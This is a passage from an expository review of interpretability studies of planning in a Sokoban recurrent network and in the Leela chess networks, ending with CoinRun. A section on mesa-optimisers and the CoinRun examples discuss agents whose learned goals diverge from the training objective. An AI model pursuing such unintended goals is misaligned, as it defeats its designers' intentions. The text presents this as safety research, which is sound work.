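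Extra computation helps this agent too. When the researchers showed it the first observation for six extra steps, it solved 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels instead of 76.6%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a 2024 study of the same network, found that the agent sometimes gives itself extra steps to compute by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

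Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers then replaced individual cycles with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps afterwards. When they retrained the agent with a waiting action that was penalized less than moving, waiting partly replaced walking in circles. These results suggest that most cycles serve to gain time.

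Another result is less convincing. The F1 score of a probe that predicted the agent's future pushes rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at other times. But the score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching times outside cycles, so the predicted plan had more room to improve during cycles.

### Channels that mark future moves

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty mark squares from which the agent will later push a box in a particular direction, and ten mark the agent's future steps in the same way. Another 29 combine several directions. The researchers call all 59 of these *path channels*. Of the remaining 37, eight mainly mark targets, eight contain the next move, and 21 have no label. Many of the maps are offset from the board by one square, and some channels mark a push with negative activations, so the researchers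 had to correct for both.

The labels of the movement channels were tested by measuring how well the activation at a square predicts a move from that square. Short-term channels predicted box pushes in the next ten steps with an AUC above 95%. Long-term channels predicted later moves, up to about 50 steps ahead, with an AUC close to or above 95%.

The network has separate long-term and short-term channels, so it can store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down, the long-term "down" channel is active there well before either push. The short-term "down" channel becomes active only after the first box has gone right, because the short-term "right" channel suppresses it until then.

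On most squares, no box will ever be pushed in a given direction, so a channel can have a high AUC and still give many false alarms, as in the coin channel example. A regression gives a rougher but more demanding measure. The researchers predicted each channel's activations from the pieces on the board and the agent's future moves. For box channels, the average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.21 with the pieces alone. These channels therefore contain much information that is not visible at the square itself, although including neighbouring squares in the regression might have narrowed the gap.

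The correlation was 0.48 for the 29 combined channels and 0.40 for the unlabelled ones, compared with 0.16 from the pieces alone. Some of the unlabelled channels probably also carry information about the plan, so the two groups are less distinct than the counts suggest.

### Erasing memory and rewriting the plan

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the agent should play badly when those channels lose information from earlier steps. To test this, the researchers recomputed the activations of a group of channels from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state, and replaced the group's real activations with the result. The channels then kept only what the network can work out in a single step.

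Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To control for the difference in group size, the researchers repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, still about four times the reduction for the other channels. This is good evidence that most of the memory the agent needs is in the path channels. It doesn't show what that memory contains, since losing any long-lasting information the agent needs would harm its play.

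Testing the labels themselves requires writing a different move into the channels. The researchers did this at 10,000 steps of play and counted how often they could get the agent to make another move. They compared the results with those of edits based on the probes from the 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole board | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
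| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box path channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The scores near 100% confirm what those channels do, but they come from the end of the computation, where the output layers read the next move, so they reveal little about planning. The researchers say the agent channels scored low because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box. They could have checked this explanation by restricting the test to those steps, but did not.

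All of these figures use a lenient count, in which an edit succeeds if at least one of the alternative directions works. The 2024 study introduced this count because the agent tended not to follow edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The probes' average success rate across the alternative directions was only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The lenient count could also include edits that succeeded for the wrong reason. An edit that always sent the agent left, whichever direction the researchers had written, would count as a success at every step where the agent had not already been going left.

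Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes combined path channels with others that only correlate with the agent's moves. The gap between 53.2% and 20.7% for agent movement supports this, but for box movement the error ranges of the channels and the probe overlap.

### How the weights build a path

To explain how the path channels get their content, the researchers started with the encoder. Because it has no nonlinear function, they could combine its two 4×4 filters with the 3×3 filter of a gate into a single 9×9 filter from the picture to the gate. This combination is exact except for effects at the edge of the board. Some of the combined filters respond to the agent, a box or a target, and others respond to a target several squares away in a particular direction.

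According to the researchers, these filters start short pieces of path at the agent, boxes and targets. In their example level, two equally good routes lead from a box to a target, and parts of both were already visible in the box channels at the second tick. This fits their interpretation of the filters, but the example covers only one level.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the pieces. A kernel is the small block of weights that connects one channel to another. If a box is on square *x* and the agent pushes it right, it lands on *x* + 1, so a path that continues to the right should also mark *x* + 1. A forward kernel does this by passing activation in the "right" channel from *x* to *x* + 1. A backward kernel passes it from *x* + 1 to *x*, which extends a path from the target towards the box. In a simplified corridor, where *p* is the activation and *w* the strength of the kernel,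 forward extension is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x+1)=w\,p(x),\qquad\text{so after } d \text{ extensions}\quad p(d)=w^{d}\,p(0).$$

Other kernels make a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. Together, these weights encode how a push changes a box's position, so the researchers call them a *transition model*.

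The clear arrow-like pattern appears in an average over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels between "down" channels, many had this pattern but most did not. An average can still be an accurate summary under one condition. For two input channels with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ and weights *k*₁ and *k*₂, the exact total is

$$k_1a_1+k_2a_2=\frac{k_1+k_2}{2}(a_1+a_2)+\frac{(k_1-k_2)(a_1-a_2)}{2}.$$

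The averaged weight accounts for only the first term. If the weights differ, the second term is zero only when the two channels are equally active. Long-term and short-term channels are often not equally active, because the network uses them for different moves at the same square. How accurately the averaged kernels summarize the weights therefore depends on the activations during play.

### Stopping, backtracking and choosing

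The network must also stop paths at walls and abandon those that lead nowhere. According to the researchers, it does both with activations of the opposite sign to those that mark moves. Obstacles produce these activations, and the extension kernels pass them along the path in the same way. A dead end at one end of a path can therefore erase the whole path.

They demonstrated this in a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued upward, turned and hit a wall. A negative activation appeared at the wall, travelled back toward the junction and weakened the branch, after which the network found the correct route. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the path went through the wall. This edit directly tests the proposed cause, and the planning failed as the account predicts.

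Where two directions compete for the same square, the kernels between short-term channels make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others. This *winner-takes-all* mechanism can turn a small lead into a clear choice. Let *a* and *b* be the activations of two directions, *s* the strength with which each supports itself, and *r* the strength with which each inhibits the other. If the gates' nonlinear functions are ignored, then

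$$a_{\text{new}}=sa-rb,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=sb-ra,\qquad \frac{a_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{new}}+b_{\text{new}}}=\frac{s+r}{s-r}\cdot\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The average strengths in the trained network are about 0.5 and 0.2, which would multiply the relative lead by 2.3 each round. A 5% lead would grow to about 64% after three rounds. With *r* = 0, the relative lead would not grow.

To test the mechanism, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active, whereas in the intact network the slightly stronger one quickly suppressed the other. With this inhibition removed, another part of the network could still have chosen between the routes, but in this level none did. The evidence again comes from a single level built for the test, and it concerns the network's internal plan rather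 than the move that followed.

The last stage turns the chosen path into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so a kernel copies the box's "down" path into an agent channel, one square higher. Other channels isolate the part of the agent's path at its current square and spread that move over the whole board, where the output layers read it. The two highest scores in the table of edits support this stage. After the move, the encoder detects the agent and box in their new positions and erases the completed part of the path.

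### Predicting what changed weights will do

Anyone who interprets weights after watching the agent play can fit the interpretation to what they saw, so predicting behaviour they have not yet seen is a better test. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this with levels much larger than the 10×10 boards the agent trained on.

The 2024 study had already found a limit to how far the agent can plan. In zig-zag levels, where the agent must take boxes through long lanes, it solved every size up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however much thinking time it had. According to the corridor formula, if *w* is less than 1, activation along a path fades with distance however long the network runs, which may be why extra time didn't help. With *w* = 0.8, only 3.5% of the activation would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 would raise *w* to 0.96 and leave 54%.

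The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that read the hidden activations by 1.2, and the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. A similar edit worked on a 40×40 version of the backtracking level. The original network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. With the edit, the plan reached much further and the agent solved the level. The main text gives the factor for this level as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the agent getting stuck at 1.4.

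This result is impressive because stronger weights could easily have ruined the agent's play. However, it is better evidence for the general idea that plans fade than for the role of the specific kernels. The successful edit scaled all the kernels that read hidden activations, including those of channels outside the plan, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. If the extension kernels were the whole explanation, scaling them alone should have been enough.

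These experiments also did not use the complete agent. Its output layers, which have 0.8 million weights, accept only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a probe that has 135 weights. The probe chose the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. In the 2024 study, the agent with this probe and no scaling solved only 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than ten squares.

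The proposed mechanism also predicts which route the agent will take. A path grows by a few squares per tick, so a short route usually connects a box to its target before a long one does, and then suppresses the longer route. On this account, the network has no number that represents the length of a route, so the agent should take a longer route if that one connects first, even though every extra step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues used this reasoning to make the agent take the longer of two routes in one level. An agent that compared the rewards of the two routes would have taken the shorter one, so this test separates the two explanations better than the scaling test does, although it covers only one level.

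### Other training runs and what remains unexplained

Training starts from random weights, so the mechanism might have been specific to one training run. The researchers therefore examined four more networks with the same architecture. They used an automatic method that labels a channel if its AUC for some future move is above 0.95. On the original network, its labels agreed only moderately with those chosen by hand, with an F1 of 73.7% for box and agent channels. The method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each new network, including two to five long-term ones. All four networks had similar extension kernels on average, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. This replication covers the labels and averaged weights, but the edits that connect them to behaviour were made on the original network.

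The researchers also followed the winner-takes-all weights through training. They report that the full structure had emerged after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total, based on the measure

$$\frac{\text{self}-\text{cross}}{|\text{self}|+|\text{cross}|}.$$

But this measure equals 1 whenever a direction's weight onto itself is positive and its weight onto the others is negative, even if both are very small. It shows when the signs changed, but the weights kept growing for the rest of training.

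Working out a mechanism of this kind still takes a lot of expert work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but no access to their results or the internet. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' 11 findings. They did best on findings about what probes can decode, and worse on those about how plans form and about causal edits. They did not discover that the agent plans both forward from boxes and backward from targets, which is the behaviour that the extension kernels are supposed to explain.

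Taufeeque and colleagues list several things their account can't explain. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and they don't know what triggers the switch. Shifting the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter which plan wins, with no obvious benefit. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart.

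The 21 unlabelled channels may be involved. The researchers describe them once as not very useful and elsewhere as sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. They are confident that these channels affect the move only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term path channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. This evidence doesn't establish their claim, because a channel can predict a move almost perfectly even if other channels also help determine it.

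### Whether the agent is a learned optimiser

A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. AI safety researchers worry about such systems because the goal might differ from the one used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues say that this network is a mesa-optimiser and that their work settles whether such agents exist.

Researchers had described networks of this kind as learned optimizers before anyone had traced the kernels. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* called an earlier maze network "technically a learned optimizer", though one with a very limited range of goals. *pacing outside the box rnns learn to plan in sokoban* called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser because extra time improved its play. The 2024 study was more cautious and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, which it defined as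 generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A probe for the value of each plan had failed, and the levels on which thinking time helped were not those that required more work from a conventional search program.

The later claim therefore depends on the kernels, particularly on backtracking and the winner-takes-all mechanism. High AUCs and successful edits show that the agent has a plan and follows it, but a network could produce a plan without comparing alternatives. The level with two routes does show the network choosing between two candidates. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and they describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

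Whether the network evaluates plans depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Its activations compete one square at a time, so it never assigns a score to a whole route. The activations also do not reflect the penalty for each step, and a built-in bias towards "down" decides ties.

There is less evidence about the agent's goal. In every training level, the agent earned reward by putting boxes on targets, and the larger test levels posed the same task. The agent's indifference to route length departs slightly from the reward, but the researchers call this departure benign. Finding out whether the agent has learned a goal that could cause serious misbehaviour would require levels where boxes and targets no longer indicate what the designers want, like the CoinRun levels where the coin is not at the end.

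## When a working mechanism does not decide the move: look-ahead in chess

A network may not act on a plan that researchers find inside it, so its choice of move needs a separate check. In one puzzle, the network of the chess engine Leela gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8% and preferred a different move. When Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection that carries information about a later move in the winning line, the probability fell to 1.0%. The connection was therefore supporting the winning move, but not enough to make it the network's first choice.

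Chess studies usually measure such effects in log odds. For a move with probability *p*, these are

$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at 50%, about −2.8 at 5.8% and about −4.6 at 1.0%. The connection raises the log odds by about 1.8, but it would have to raise them by more than 4.6 to bring the move above 50%. A nonzero effect shows only that a mechanism contributes to the output. To claim that it decides the move, a researcher has to show that its contribution outweighs everything else in the network that favours other moves.

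### Evidence that the network looks ahead

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it runs without search. They count a turn by either player as one move, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, White has only lost a knight.

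To find puzzles that are hard to solve without foresight, the researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They removed those in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave a probability above 10% to any of the player's moves in the winning line. They also required Leela to give each of these moves at least 50%, and the small network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

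The researchers also used the small network to choose altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds by no more than 0.2. It then chose the one that changed the small network's probabilities least. For example, an enemy pawn that attacks the knight's landing square would affect both networks, and patching would then reveal only a simple rule about attacked squares. A change that affects only Leela is more likely to involve something that Leela computes and the small network doesn't.

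Patching one square at a time showed that the landing square of the third move matters before anyone has made that move. In the example, this square is h4, which the knight move doesn't involve. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered squares and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

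One attention head in layer 12 seems to pass this information back to the first move. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. When the researchers zeroed the connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend to squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads that matched the piece landing there. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

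They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. If *h* with the subscript *y* is the list of activations at square *y*, and *t*₁ is the landing square of the first move, the probe gives each square the score

$$h_y^{T}\,U^{T}V\,h_{t_1},$$

apart from a constant, where training sets the matrices *U* and *V*. The score has the same form as the one an attention head uses to decide how strongly one square attends to another. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because the selected puzzles have a single best line.

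Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines. They left out puzzles that Leela gets wrong because there was no reason to expect the best line in its activations. Excluding those puzzles was a sensible way to show that look-ahead exists, but it means the study can't measure how often the network computes a winning line and plays a different move.

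The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. In the remaining puzzles the effects were weaker, and cutting the single connection in layer 12 even had less effect than cutting all the others in the head.

### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

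*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, extends these tests to the fifth and seventh moves and sorts puzzles by where the moves land. In the pattern 112, for example, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in the pattern 11223, where the opponent twice captures the piece that has just moved, but almost no effect in 11233. A probe could still predict the seventh move's landing square better than one trained on a random network, but its accuracy was low.

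The head in layer 12 had its largest effect in pattern 112 and was more important in puzzles that end in checkmate. No head had a strong effect in puzzles where all three moves land on different squares. "Leela looks ahead" therefore describes several mechanisms, which are active in different kinds of position. Evidence from one kind of position is a poor guide to another.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. This suggests that later consequences influence the choice between lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. However, Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

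### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles that Leela fails to solve. They first needed to know which move the network would choose if its computation stopped early. The *logit lens*, a method that an anonymous blogger introduced for language models in 2020, answers this by passing the activations of a middle layer directly to the output head. (Logits are the scores that a network turns into probabilities.)

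Leela's architecture makes this harder. Each of its layers updates the activations *h* twice, first with an attention step *A* and then with a feed-forward step *F*:

$$h' = N\big(\alpha h + A(h)\big),\qquad h_{\text{new}} = N\big(\alpha h' + F(h')\big).$$

The function *N* rescales each square's activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by learned scales and adds learned constants. The number α is about 2.34. Most current language models don't rescale the running total itself this way, so a researcher can skip the later layers. In Leela, skipping them would send activations to the output head in a form it doesn't normally receive.

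To read out layer *k*, Sandmann and colleagues set *A* and *F* to zero in every later layer but kept the rescaling and the learned scales. They dropped the learned constants because these are also contributions from later layers. They then passed the activations of all 64 squares to the policy head, which gave a probability for every legal move. This readout requires no training. Some other methods train a decoder to reproduce the final output from a middle layer, which would tend to remove the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

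The readouts' moves make some sense as chess. In a tournament between readouts from different layers, Elo ratings rose from 351 for the input encoding to 1,670 for layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The full network reached 2,268. In one example puzzle, the early layers ranked captures highest, and the correct move, a knight sacrifice, first ranked top at layer 6. A check that loses the queen ranked above it at layers 9 and 10, as did a rook move at layer 12, but the last two layers put the sacrifice first again. Across 10,000 positions, the layers' move rankings had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12.

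### Forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when given the later positions. Meeting this requirement shows that the network can finish the winning line once it has begun, but not that it computed the line in advance.

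Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one in 68.3%. The sacrifice figure is partly a result of the filter, which also favours sacrifices among solved puzzles. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

In most forgotten puzzles, the network loses the correct move at the very end. The correct move ranked first in 43.7% of these puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of the final layer. The last feed-forward step then ranked another move first in all of them. Several other Leela networks also have forgotten puzzles, although the researchers studied the causes in only one.

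### What the readout can distort

The statement that a middle layer "solves" a puzzle is easy to overinterpret. The network never plays the move read out from that layer, and later layers may need the same activations for something else. When the readout comes from an early layer, the policy head also receives activations unlike those it was trained on, even after rescaling. This mismatch should be smaller near the end of the network, where the readout skips fewer layers. Keeping the learned constants instead of dropping them changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so this choice has little effect.

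Some middle layers may arrive at the correct move by luck. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of more than a dozen layers ranks the correct move first. The correct move is a capture in 77.9% of these puzzles, so a layer that favours captures will sometimes rank it first without computing the moves that follow.

A partial result can also look like a decision. Suppose the layers up to 13 score the strength of an attack, giving a sacrifice 3 points and a quiet move 2, and the final layer then subtracts 1.5 points for the lost piece. The readout at layer 13 would rank the sacrifice first whether or not it works, and the final layer would always switch to the quiet move. The puzzle would count as forgotten only if the sacrifice wins, since the switch would otherwise correct a mistake, even though the network does the same thing in both cases.

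The results for solved puzzles are consistent with this. The readout at layer 13 gives the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves, so the final layer often improves the network's choice. The word "override" accurately describes the final layer's effect on the readouts for the forgotten puzzles, but it does not mean that the network reached a finished decision and then reversed it.

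### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Activation patching doesn't depend on the readout, because it measures the effect on the network's output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move mattered more than most other squares. In 61.6% of the puzzles, the single connection in layer 12 had a larger effect than all the others in its head combined. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

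To estimate how often look-ahead is present, the researchers compared the effect of patching the third move's square with the effects of patching random squares. The effect for the third move's square exceeded the 95th percentile of the random effects in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way. If that square were no different from a random one, this would happen in about 5% of puzzles.

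They also tested whether the correct move in the readout depends on look-ahead. In the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was in first place at layer 13, cutting the connection in layer 12 removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% when they cut the most active other connection in the same head. When they also cut a similar connection in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control. These percentages are lower limits, because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other routes. Still, in many puzzles nobody has shown that the middle-layer solution came from look-ahead.

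The tests that Jenner and colleagues used to detect look-ahead therefore also succeed in puzzles that the network gets wrong. They are good evidence that the mechanism is active, but they don't show whether it decides the move or something else outweighs it. Someone who predicted Leela's moves from these tests alone would predict the winning move in thousands of puzzles where Leela plays another one.

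### The value estimate and the training target

Leela's value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move that the policy head prefers. The researchers obtained these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, which amounts to a search one move deep. The estimates therefore do not prove that the network had already computed the answer from the original position.

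| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a win in the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Estimated chance of a win after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Median probability of the correct move, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Search visits the correct move most often | 99.4% | 100.0% |

In the puzzle position itself, the value head considers a draw more likely than a win and a loss more likely too. The two heads therefore agree when they receive the same position. Sandmann and colleagues confirmed this with a formula that relates the value of a position *s* to the values of the positions that follow it:

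$$V(s)\approx\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m),$$

where *s* with the subscript *m* is the position after move *m*. For the chance of winning, the right side averaged 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the correct move, which has a small probability but usually leads to a win. The value estimate thus reflects a small chance of playing the right move, and is no evidence of hidden certainty that the move wins.

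A mistake of this kind could also come from the training target, because the policy head learns to imitate a search and that search might favour the safe move. The researchers ran the original search on each puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution, which rules out the target as the source of the error. The network presumably learned something from other positions that works badly here.

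Another comparison is less informative. The readout at layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The researchers had sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right, so a difference in this direction was almost inevitable.

### Steering away from safe play

The frequent replacement of sacrifices by quiet moves suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the network had learned a preference for safe play. To measure this at each layer, they used concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as the safety of the player's king. If *c* gives the value of a concept and π with the subscript ℓ the probabilities read out at layer ℓ, then

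$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

is the average change in the concept when a player chooses moves with those probabilities. In ordinary positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the concept's weight in the final output, and averaged the result over 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares. They then added this average direction to the activations at every square, or subtracted it. The best setting lowered the weight on reducing the opponent's threats, using an edit at layer 13 that was half the average size of the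 activations there. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which were used to choose the setting.

On the general collection, the same edit solved 519 puzzles that the network had missed and failed 129 that it had solved. When the researchers chose the edit's strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, with strengths chosen the same way, helped much less on average, so the improvement depends on the direction of the edit.

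### Whether caution caused the errors

Steering the network to be less cautious corrects most of these errors, but this does not establish that caution caused them. Suppose the correct sacrifice scores 1 point below a quiet move because the network has misjudged a pawn structure. An edit that gives every sacrifice 2 extra points would still correct the error, although caution had nothing to do with it. Such an edit would do especially well on puzzles, because the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice.

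Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection. The first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so steering might help just by favouring such moves. They measured how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes these types of move from others, and compared this with how well steering along the concept works. The rank correlation was 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than expected from this relationship, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better. Move types seem to explain only part of the recovery.

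The edit also solved 34.4% of the general-collection puzzles that no layer's readout had solved. These puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, or at least none that the readout could detect. The edit must therefore do something more general than remove an override, such as making the network better at finding attacking moves.

A different experiment gives more support to their explanation. Steering layer 2 towards attacks on the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, but the readouts of the following layers hardly changed. About three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared in the final layer. This suggests that the edit weakened whatever the final layer normally does to the correct move, and did not produce a stronger solution in earlier layers. The experiment doesn't show that this final-layer effect depends on safety.

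A more direct test would use the forgotten puzzles in which the network replaces the correct move with another capture or check. If the problem is caution, steering should recover far fewer of these than of the puzzles where the network plays a quiet move. Researchers could also look for the parts of the final feed-forward step that lower the probability of sacrifices, check whether they respond to danger, and remove only those. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the preferences work inside the network. Their results make caution a plausible main cause, but the 71.7% is the share of errors the edit can correct, which may differ from the share caution produced.

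### Tracing a missed checkmate in a newer network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to provide more of this missing detail for BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained *sparse replacement layers* to imitate the network's own layers. For the feed-forward layers they used transcoders, as WeightLens does, and for the attention layers they used a similar method. With these replacements, researchers can follow information from square to square as well as from layer to layer.

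To build what they call a *reasoning pathway* for a move, the researchers removed each active feature in turn and recorded how the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features and connected two of them if removing the earlier one changed the activation of the later one. Across a sample of positions, the pathways for the network's top two moves shared only 7.05% of their features. The features that support a winning move can therefore be largely different from those that support the move the network plays.

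The researchers checked many of the features against rules that a program can apply to a chess position. A feature for the player's own pawns had perfect precision and recall. Tactical features did worse. One for squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate had 67.0% precision and 10.0% recall, perhaps because it responds to a narrower pattern than the rule describes. The researchers describe another feature as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, but the rule for it tests only for check.

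Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives a pawn capture 35.8%. The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three attention features that carry information from d3 to h7, and blocking this information reduced the checkmating move's probability to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution reduced it to 0.7%, but this reverses the contribution instead of only removing it, so it is weaker evidence of the features' normal role.

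Another edit tested a more specific prediction. A black rook protects g7 but not h7, and one feature marks the squares that such a rook protects. When the researchers copied this feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%, as expected if later layers use the feature to determine whether the rook can recapture.

To explain why the network prefers the pawn capture, Lin and colleagues looked at White's pawn on g2. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. The close agreement is a good check on the feature, because the second result doesn't depend on the replacement layers. They conclude that the network overvalues defence in this position, an explanation much like that of Sandmann and colleagues.

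The evidence for that conclusion is thinner. A pawn on g2 protects White's queen on h3, so removing the pawn makes it riskier to leave the queen there. The network may switch to the checkmate because the alternative has become worse, which doesn't establish that it had overvalued defence before. The researchers also edited a feature related to exchanging queens, which they think carries the pawn's effect. This raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature, so most of the pawn's effect must reach the output in some other way.

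## Which observations and how many steps a check covers

Lin and colleagues traced a missed checkmate in a single chess position, and the look-ahead studies used puzzles chosen because they are hard to solve without foresight. Such results can be correct but still provide little evidence about other positions. A check's *coverage* is the observations it uses, the changes it makes and the number of steps it follows the agent. A claim that goes beyond this coverage needs separate support.

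### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun network from 2020 had a feature that responded to coins and could raise the value estimate. Every frame used to establish this came from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The 2020 network did the same when they ran it in the altered levels, unless it happened to run into the coin. The label "coin" may have been right for ordinary levels, but anyone who inferred from it that the agent was seeking coins would have predicted the wrong route in the altered ones.

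Counting collected coins would not have shown whether the agent was seeking them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with moved coins, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Coins often lie on the way to the right, so an agent collects many of them without seeking any. The standard agent could have collected more simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

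The policy and the value estimate also seem to have learned different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate (n = 950), which rose as the agent approached the wall at the end. But when the researchers made a wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials, so its policy fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". Checking only the value estimate would therefore have suggested the wrong goal for the policy.

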